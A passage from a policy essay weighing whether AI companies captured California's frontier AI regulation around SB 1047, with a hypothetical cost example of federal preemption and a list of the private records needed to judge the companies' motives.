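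Weak, corrosive capture of California's frontier AI policy is plausible but unproven. The case for capture would be much stronger if Newsom's records showed that he planned to sign SB 1047 until companies pressed him not to, and weaker if his advisers had raised the problem of small models before the companies did.

### How both charges could be true

Both charges may be true simply because they apply to different companies. Meta fought SB 1047, while Anthropic came to cautiously favor it. A critic who attributes both positions to "the AI industry" can make it look more devious than it is. Companies can also change their minds as the technology or their place in the market changes.

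One law could also give a leading lab both an entry barrier and a weaker safety rule, because a rule's cost is separate from the protection it provides. Suppose state laws cost the lab $100 million a year and exempt a small rival. A federal law then replaces them with paperwork that costs every developer $10 million a year and prevents fewer accidents. The lab saves $90 million a year, while the rival pays $10 million more.

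This is most likely to happen when a federal law overrides state law, so the details of any replacement need close attention. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues that AI needs regulation but that the government should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Holding that position does not require choosing between the two charges. Legislators could apply it by asking for independent estimates of what each duty would cost developers of different sizes and how much risk it would remove.

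Researchers who want to judge the companies' motives need evidence that is still private. Internal forecasts would be the most useful, especially any that estimate how a safety rule would affect a company's market share. All the drafts and amendments that companies gave legislators would show whether their private requests matched their public letters. Records of what trade associations asked for, and which members paid for it, would show whether a company that publicly supported a bill was also funding the opposition.
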